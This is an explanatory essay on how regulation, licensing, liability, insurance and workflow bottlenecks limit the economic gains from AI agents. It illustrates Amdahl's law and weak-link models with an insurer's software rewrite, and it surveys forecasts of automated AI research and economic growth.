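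American firms face more uncertainty about which rules will apply. The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and a draft federal bill would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). An employer that hires in many states might have to prepare for rules that never take effect.

Most of these rules concern decisions about people. They rarely apply to work on the engineering ladder, such as fixing the insurer's refund bug or writing its tax module. But American insurers must usually file their premiums with state regulators, and some states must approve them before they take effect. In those states, an insurer would still have to wait for approval even if an agent recalculated every premium overnight.

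### Seals, opinions and signatures

In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a seal on the drawings for a building or bridge. Engineers may seal only work they did themselves or directed closely enough to be in "responsible charge" of it. An AI agent can prepare the drawings, much as a junior engineer does, but the person who seals them must understand the design well enough to defend it. A licence usually takes a degree, exams and about four years of experience, so the number of people who can seal drawings can't rise as fast as the number of agents.

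Suppose a licensed engineer works 1,800 hours a year and spends 60 hours checking each building, which is enough time for 30 buildings. If AI agents let the firm design 90, it must either add two more licensed engineers or cut the checking to 20 hours per building. The licensing rules set no minimum hours. Good software for checking loads and dimensions could make 20 hours sufficient, but a firm under pressure could also cut to 20 hours when the checks need longer.

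An auditor's opinion states whether a company's accounts give a fair picture. Agents could help a lot because they can read every entry in a ledger, where people usually test a sample. But the audit firm must have enough evidence for its opinion and must record the work so that an experienced auditor from outside the team could follow it. An agent would therefore have to show which tests it ran, what it found and why the exceptions didn't matter, rather than just report that the entries look fine.

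Legal practice rules generally allow lawyers to use AI but leave them responsible for the result. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but faulted the lawyers for failing to check the citations and then standing by them. Selling AI legal advice directly to the public is harder, because US states restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with some exceptions.

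Most software has no equivalent of the engineer's seal. The insurer must approve the tax module internally before releasing it, but its programmers need no licence. This is probably one reason AI has taken on higher-value work faster in software than in structural engineering, although software is also easier to test.

A state can change which decisions require a professional's approval. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. After that, the number of renewals doesn't depend on how many doctors are available to approve them. Renewals suit this approach because a doctor has already chosen the drug.

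### Who pays for a mistake

A firm that uses an AI system is usually liable to its customers for what the system does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but an American insurer would be unwise to assume that it could refuse to honour a discount its AI agent had promised.

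The company that makes the software may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In 2024, a federal judge in California accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used it, and in 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants. The judge didn't decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated.

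New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Under them, someone injured by defective AI can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The rules cover injury and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses, such as an inflated insurance bill.

Contracts divide the remaining losses between firms. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the insurer pays $100,000 a year for an agent and a wrong tax rate costs it $2 million, the insurer would bear at least $1.9 million of the loss under such a limit, even if the supplier was at fault. A large customer may negotiate a higher limit, but a supplier that charges $35 for a run has little reason to accept unlimited liability for it.

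Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A firm whose general liability policy includes such an exclusion may have no cover when AI output causes an injury or defames somebody.

Insurers have reason to worry about many customers using the same model. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $1 million AI loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay $100 million on average, and usually between $90 million and $110 million. If one shared fault causes them all, the average is still $100 million, but there is a 1% chance of a $10 billion bill, which could bankrupt an insurer that could easily cover the independent losses.

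An exclusion barely changes the calculation for the insurer's $800 feature, because a large firm can absorb a $50,000 error. It matters much more to a small engineering practice that one collapsed roof could ruin. Some insurers now sell separate AI cover, often after testing the system, so a small practice has another option if it can afford the premium.

### Whether rules have slowed adoption

Firms often say in surveys that regulation holds them back, but that answer is easy to give and may hide other problems, such as weak results. Predictions are also common. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30-day review could delay access to new capabilities, which is plausible but is a prediction rather than a measured effect.

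Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT provides better evidence. Action by the data protection authority made the service unavailable for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass internet blocks rose. The ban clearly disrupted work, but only briefly. Programmers relied on ChatGPT much less in 2023 than they rely on agents now, and a large employer would find it harder to evade a ban than an individual would.

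AI adoption varies widely within the EU, which suggests that EU-wide rules aren't the main influence on it. Eurostat reports that 42% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with about 5% of Romanian ones. The AI Act and the GDPR apply in both countries, though adoption might have been higher in both without them. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems haven't started, so they can't have had much direct effect, but firms may have avoided some projects in anticipation.

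Some rules have little effect even once they apply. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. Employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. But because most employers can treat the law as irrelevant, it probably hasn't slowed them much.

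The main reply to complaints about regulation is that clear rules can speed adoption. The European Union attributes part of the unexpectedly heavy burden of its AI Act to delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. In the United States, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the new vetting left some in the industry wanting Biden-style regulation back. Anthropic wants strong rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep their tests classified but publish a computing-power or capability threshold so that developers know whether to expect a review.

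Predictable review times can reduce delays even when the average review is no shorter. Suppose the insurer needs 30 days to prepare its staff for a new model, and it starts when the government's review starts. If every review takes 30 days, the review adds no delay. If half take 10 days and half take 50, the average is still 30 days, but the insurer waits 40 days on average, because it still needs 30 days to prepare when the review is short and must wait 50 when it is long.

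Medical regulators already offer some of this predictability. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers get certain future changes to an AI device approved in advance, so they don't need a new review for each one. But clarity doesn't help much when a rule requires scarce labour. If a law required a doctor to approve every prescription renewal, patients would still have to wait for a doctor, however clear the law was.

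## How the limits combine, and what forecasters expect

Speeding up one step of a project saves, at most, the time that step used to take. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about programs that run on several processors at once. If AI does a share f of the work a times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole job:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/a)

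### The binding limit at the insurer

Coding and testing take 220 of the 400 hours in the insurer's rewrite of its tax module, so f is 0.55. If agents do both ten times as fast, the job takes 202 hours, a speed-up of 1.98. If better models also halve the time for specification and review, it takes 147 hours, a speed-up of 2.7. Data access, approvals, rollout and training take the remaining 70 hours. Unless those steps get shorter, the speed-up can't exceed 5.7, even if everything else is instant.

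The binding limit at any given moment is the one whose removal would speed up the work most. Recalculating the total time with each step removed in turn shows which limit that is.

| Situation | Total hours | Binding limit | Further speed-up from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | Coding (160 hours) | 1.7 times |
| Coding and testing ten times faster | 202 | Specification (60 hours) | 1.4 times |
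| Specification and review also halved | 147 | Access and approvals (40 hours) | 1.4 times |
| All four of those steps instant | 70 | Access and approvals (40 hours) | 2.3 times |

After the first improvement, coding is no longer the main limit. Making coding and testing instant would save only another 22 hours compared with the third row.

The binding limit can be different in calendar time. Suppose four people could do the other 360 hours of work in a little over two weeks, but first have to wait eight weeks for records and sign-off. The project then takes about ten weeks. Doing the coding and testing ten times as fast saves just over one week, while halving the wait saves four. Approvals are the binding limit from the start, although they account for only a tenth of the hours.

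### O-rings and weak links

Economists have similar models for whole firms and economies. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin good work elsewhere.

Because the steps' success rates multiply, improving one step also helps more when the others are more reliable. If six steps each go right 90% of the time, the project succeeds 53% of the time, and raising one step to 99% adds five percentage points. If the other five steps are already at 99%, the same improvement adds nine. As AI gets better at coding, the insurer therefore gains more from a good specification and has more reason to pay a skilled person to write it.

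Amdahl's law assumes that a firm can't make up for a slow step by doing more of a fast one. The weak-link models of the economist Charles Jones and his co-authors treat this as a matter of degree, measured by a substitution parameter, σ. The formula METR uses for researchers' speed-up has the same form:

[f × a^(σ−1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is zero, the firm needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. A higher σ means that cheap work can replace more of the expensive work. For example, the insurer might specify less in advance and have agents build three versions of the module for its tax staff to compare. With f at 0.55, the choice of σ makes a large difference:

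| σ | Coding and testing 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | No ceiling |

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a model with σ below one to American economic history. In their projection, automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. People still do some of the tasks, and those tasks limit how much the automated ones add to output.

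Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) also treats tasks as complements, yet it can produce growth much faster than any on record. In the model, investment in chips and research makes AI more capable, more capable AI can do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. AI can take over nearly all tasks in GATE within a few decades or sooner, so few tasks remain to slow the rest. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast, the whole job speeds up 2.2 times when that share is 55%, 9 times when it is 90%, and 50 times when it is 99%.

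The two models therefore differ mostly in how quickly AI reaches the last tasks. GATE is useful for exploring what would follow if AI reached them soon, but it does not include delays such as a security team taking twelve months to approve an application.

### Redesigning the work

These calculations assume a fixed list of steps, but a firm can change it. The insurer could buy a tax module instead of rewriting its own. A new competitor with no old billing system would have no undocumented oddities to preserve, so it could skip much of the specification. If the insurer turned routine approvals into code and rolled the module out in fewer stages, it might cut the 70 slow hours to 20, which would raise its maximum speed-up from 5.7 times to 20 times.

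Factories did something similar with electricity, as the economic historian Paul David describes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which brought modest savings. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then spread out on one floor, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work.

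This history supports the objection, since the firms that gained most had removed an old constraint. But the change took about 40 years. Power stations opened in the early 1880s. Electric motors supplied about 5% of American factories' mechanical power in 1900 and half around 1920. Firms can adopt agents faster because they don't need new buildings, and agents can do some of the reorganising. However, the insurer can't redesign a state regulator, and its managers may be slow to give up approvals that protect them from blame.

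### Forecasts of automated AI research

The fastest prominent forecasts start with AI research, because AI that improved itself could then learn other work sooner. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding, then automates AI research, and becomes superintelligent (much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks), all during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. A reply on the AI newsletter Interconnects explains part of the reasoning. Once AI can do all the coding, automating the rest of AI research might take people about five more years without AI help, but it should take less time with AI doing the coding.

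Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since moved its dates in both directions. In December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

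The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

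| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

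This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods depend on METR's very uncertain estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report. Another problem is that, in August, even the full model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one Lifland and colleagues now infer. Discarding the runs that missed this acceleration is a sensible temporary fix, but the remaining runs may share whatever fault caused the miss, which the group hasn't firmly identified.

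OpenAI's timetable is slightly slower. The Information reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in autumn 2025 that the company would have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the more advanced system would be able to set its own research questions. OpenAI expects it to work under human supervision, so the company could meet the 2028 target without a superhuman AI researcher.

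In March, Cotra raised her forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to over 100 hours, after Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. She also suggested that very long projects may not be much harder than tasks of a few weeks, because teams can split them into parts. If so, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. She doubts this will fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

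On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without needing people by the end of 2026, and thought this much more likely within three to five years. By November she was more worried. She calculated that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Others also shortened their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain.

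Surveys of AI researchers have produced much later dates, but the answers depend heavily on the question. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two milestones should be close together, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of either.

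### Forecasts of slow economic change

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of output for given labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The calculation has three main inputs. AI could affect about 20% of work by value, firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within ten years, and costs there would fall by about 14%:

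20% × 23% × 14% ≈ 0.66% (before rounding the inputs)

If twice as much of the exposed work became profitable to automate and the savings were twice as large, Acemoglu's estimate of the gain would rise to 2.6%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other studies' figures into the same framework in *AI and Growth* (2024), and their median was about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu based his cost savings on early studies of chat-based tools, which can do much less than agents. His method also leaves out new products and any effect of AI on the speed of research.

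Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. They compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn readers not to treat a disappointing model as support for their thesis. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute it, because the thesis is mainly about how quickly people and organisations change.

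They still hold this view after a year of rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended work. When they had leading agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

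### The record so far

Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. The table adds results from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and from METR.

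| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon (most members of a forecasting panel) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (AI researchers, 2024) | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, with formal validation still to come |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
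| Largest AI company's annualised revenue (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (*AI 2027*) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| METR's 50% time horizon (Cotra, March 2026) | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
| Effect on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Cotra's March forecast looks too high, although METR has since changed its tasks. Going from 40 hours to 100 requires 1.3 doublings, which would take less than five months at METR's November pace. She also gave a 10% chance of fully automated research in 2026. That almost certainly won't happen, since people still set OpenAI's research priorities, but events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so one miss doesn't discredit her estimate.

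*AI 2027* has been fairly accurate for such an aggressive scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February that its measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July raised that estimate to about 75%. At 75%, the 20 months from April 2025 to December 2026 would cover 15 months of the scenario. They graded their own work but published the individual predictions.

A critique on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that one component was below the average. By the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the predicted amount. This speed-up matters more than revenue or benchmark scores because the rest of the scenario depends on it. By November, the group thought the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within a year, or at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong. METR's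 investigation gives some support to the first explanation, but an estimate that can change this much isn't yet a secure basis for a forecast.

OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it met its September target for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But agents still often need help. In October they finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without any. Todd found that company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months took six to 18. If the automated researcher planned for March 2028 also took one to three times as long as expected, counting from autumn 2025, it would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033.

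It is too early to judge the slow forecasts as a whole. Acemoglu's 0.66% comes to less than 0.07% a year, too little to detect in national statistics. His first two inputs imply that AI would affect about 4.6% of work within ten years, but Todd reports that 5.7% of work tasks already involved AI by the end of 2025. Using AI for a task is easier than saving money by doing so, so this casts more doubt on his adoption estimate than on his conclusion. The lack of a large effect on GDP or jobs fits the slow forecasts, but most people who expected fast technical progress predicted that too.

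### Whether AI research speeds itself up

AI can speed up research a lot without making progress keep accelerating. Suppose the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed, and each doubling of AI's capability multiplies total research effort by e, because the better AI does more of the research. Suppose also that each doubling takes n times as much effort as the last, because researchers have used up the easier ideas. Each doubling then takes n/e times as long as the one before.

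If the first doubling takes six months and n is 2, the results are:

| Effort after each doubling (e) | Time for the next doubling | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | A third longer | 58 months |
| 2 times | The same | 30 months |
| 2.5 times | A fifth shorter | 20 months |

If the pattern in the last row never stopped, infinitely many doublings would fit into 30 months, which is why people call this case an intelligence explosion. In reality, a shortage of chips or some other limit would end it. More chips and staff would shorten the times in every row.

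Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first two stages determine e, and the third determines n. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger, the second slightly stronger and the third a bit stronger. He concludes that AI may soon automate its own research, but that it is still unclear whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

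The second stage is uncertain because researchers need chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally at first and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double total research effort. If σ is 0.8, it could raise effort 16-fold. The twofold limit is hard to reconcile with METR's findings. If better methods supply half of AI's progress, as Cotra assumes, doubling research effort would make overall progress at most 1.5 times as fast, while Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has made it 1.7 times as fast. But Davidson finds it plausible that a shortage of chips will cap progress at several times today's pace.

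Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He wrote in September, before METR published its findings on Anthropic, and relied partly on OpenAI data. His estimate could be too low for Anthropic but about right for OpenAI.

A more recent objection is that AI may account for less of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Some increase in that growth rate seems likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

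Tadepalli also doubts the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal emoji polls. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3. That figure understates AI's total effect because it leaves out what GPT-5.2 already contributed. But GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so the answer is a fair guide to the past year, when Anthropic's progress doubled.

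AI is probably making AI research faster, but there is no good evidence yet that this feedback loop can sustain itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, and what share of their research budget goes to computing instead of people. If AI could replace most researchers, that share should rise sharply. Companies could report it confidentially to governments to give them better evidence than informal polls.

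### How replaceable the slow steps are

Even a superhuman AI researcher might not be able to run the insurer's billing department. Lifland and colleagues assume that going from automated AI research to automated office work mostly takes more AI research. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings aren't evidence about this step, and that people who expect slow progress think the step depends on collecting data from other fields. For example, the results of the insurer's pricing decisions take months to appear, however clever the researcher is.

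In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate a broader version of this point. Narayanan has argued that a system such as a self-driving car has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from those failures. Developers must wait for that real-world experience, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Simulation can replace some of it, as it does for chips, but only where the simulator is accurate enough.

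Slow steps can also get faster. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of new drugs, where AI may speed up discovery but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. This narrows their disagreement with those who expect rapid change. Both sides accept that trials could become shorter, but they differ on how soon that will happen and whether more capable AI would be enough to cause it.

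The insurer's rewrite shows how the two disagreements interact. Suppose AI speeds up specification, coding, testing and review, which together take 330 hours without it. The other steps take their original 70 hours, or 20 if they are redesigned.

| Speed of AI on the 330 hours | Slow steps take 70 hours | Slow steps take 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 3.9 times faster overall | 7.5 times |
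| 100 times faster | 5.5 times | 17 times |

If AI is already ten times faster, the insurer gains more from the redesign than from another tenfold improvement in AI. The redesign also helps more as AI improves, making the project 1.9 times as fast in the first row and 3.1 times as fast in the second. Self-accelerating research would therefore give firms a stronger reason to shorten their approvals, but managers, vendors and regulators would still have to agree to the changes.
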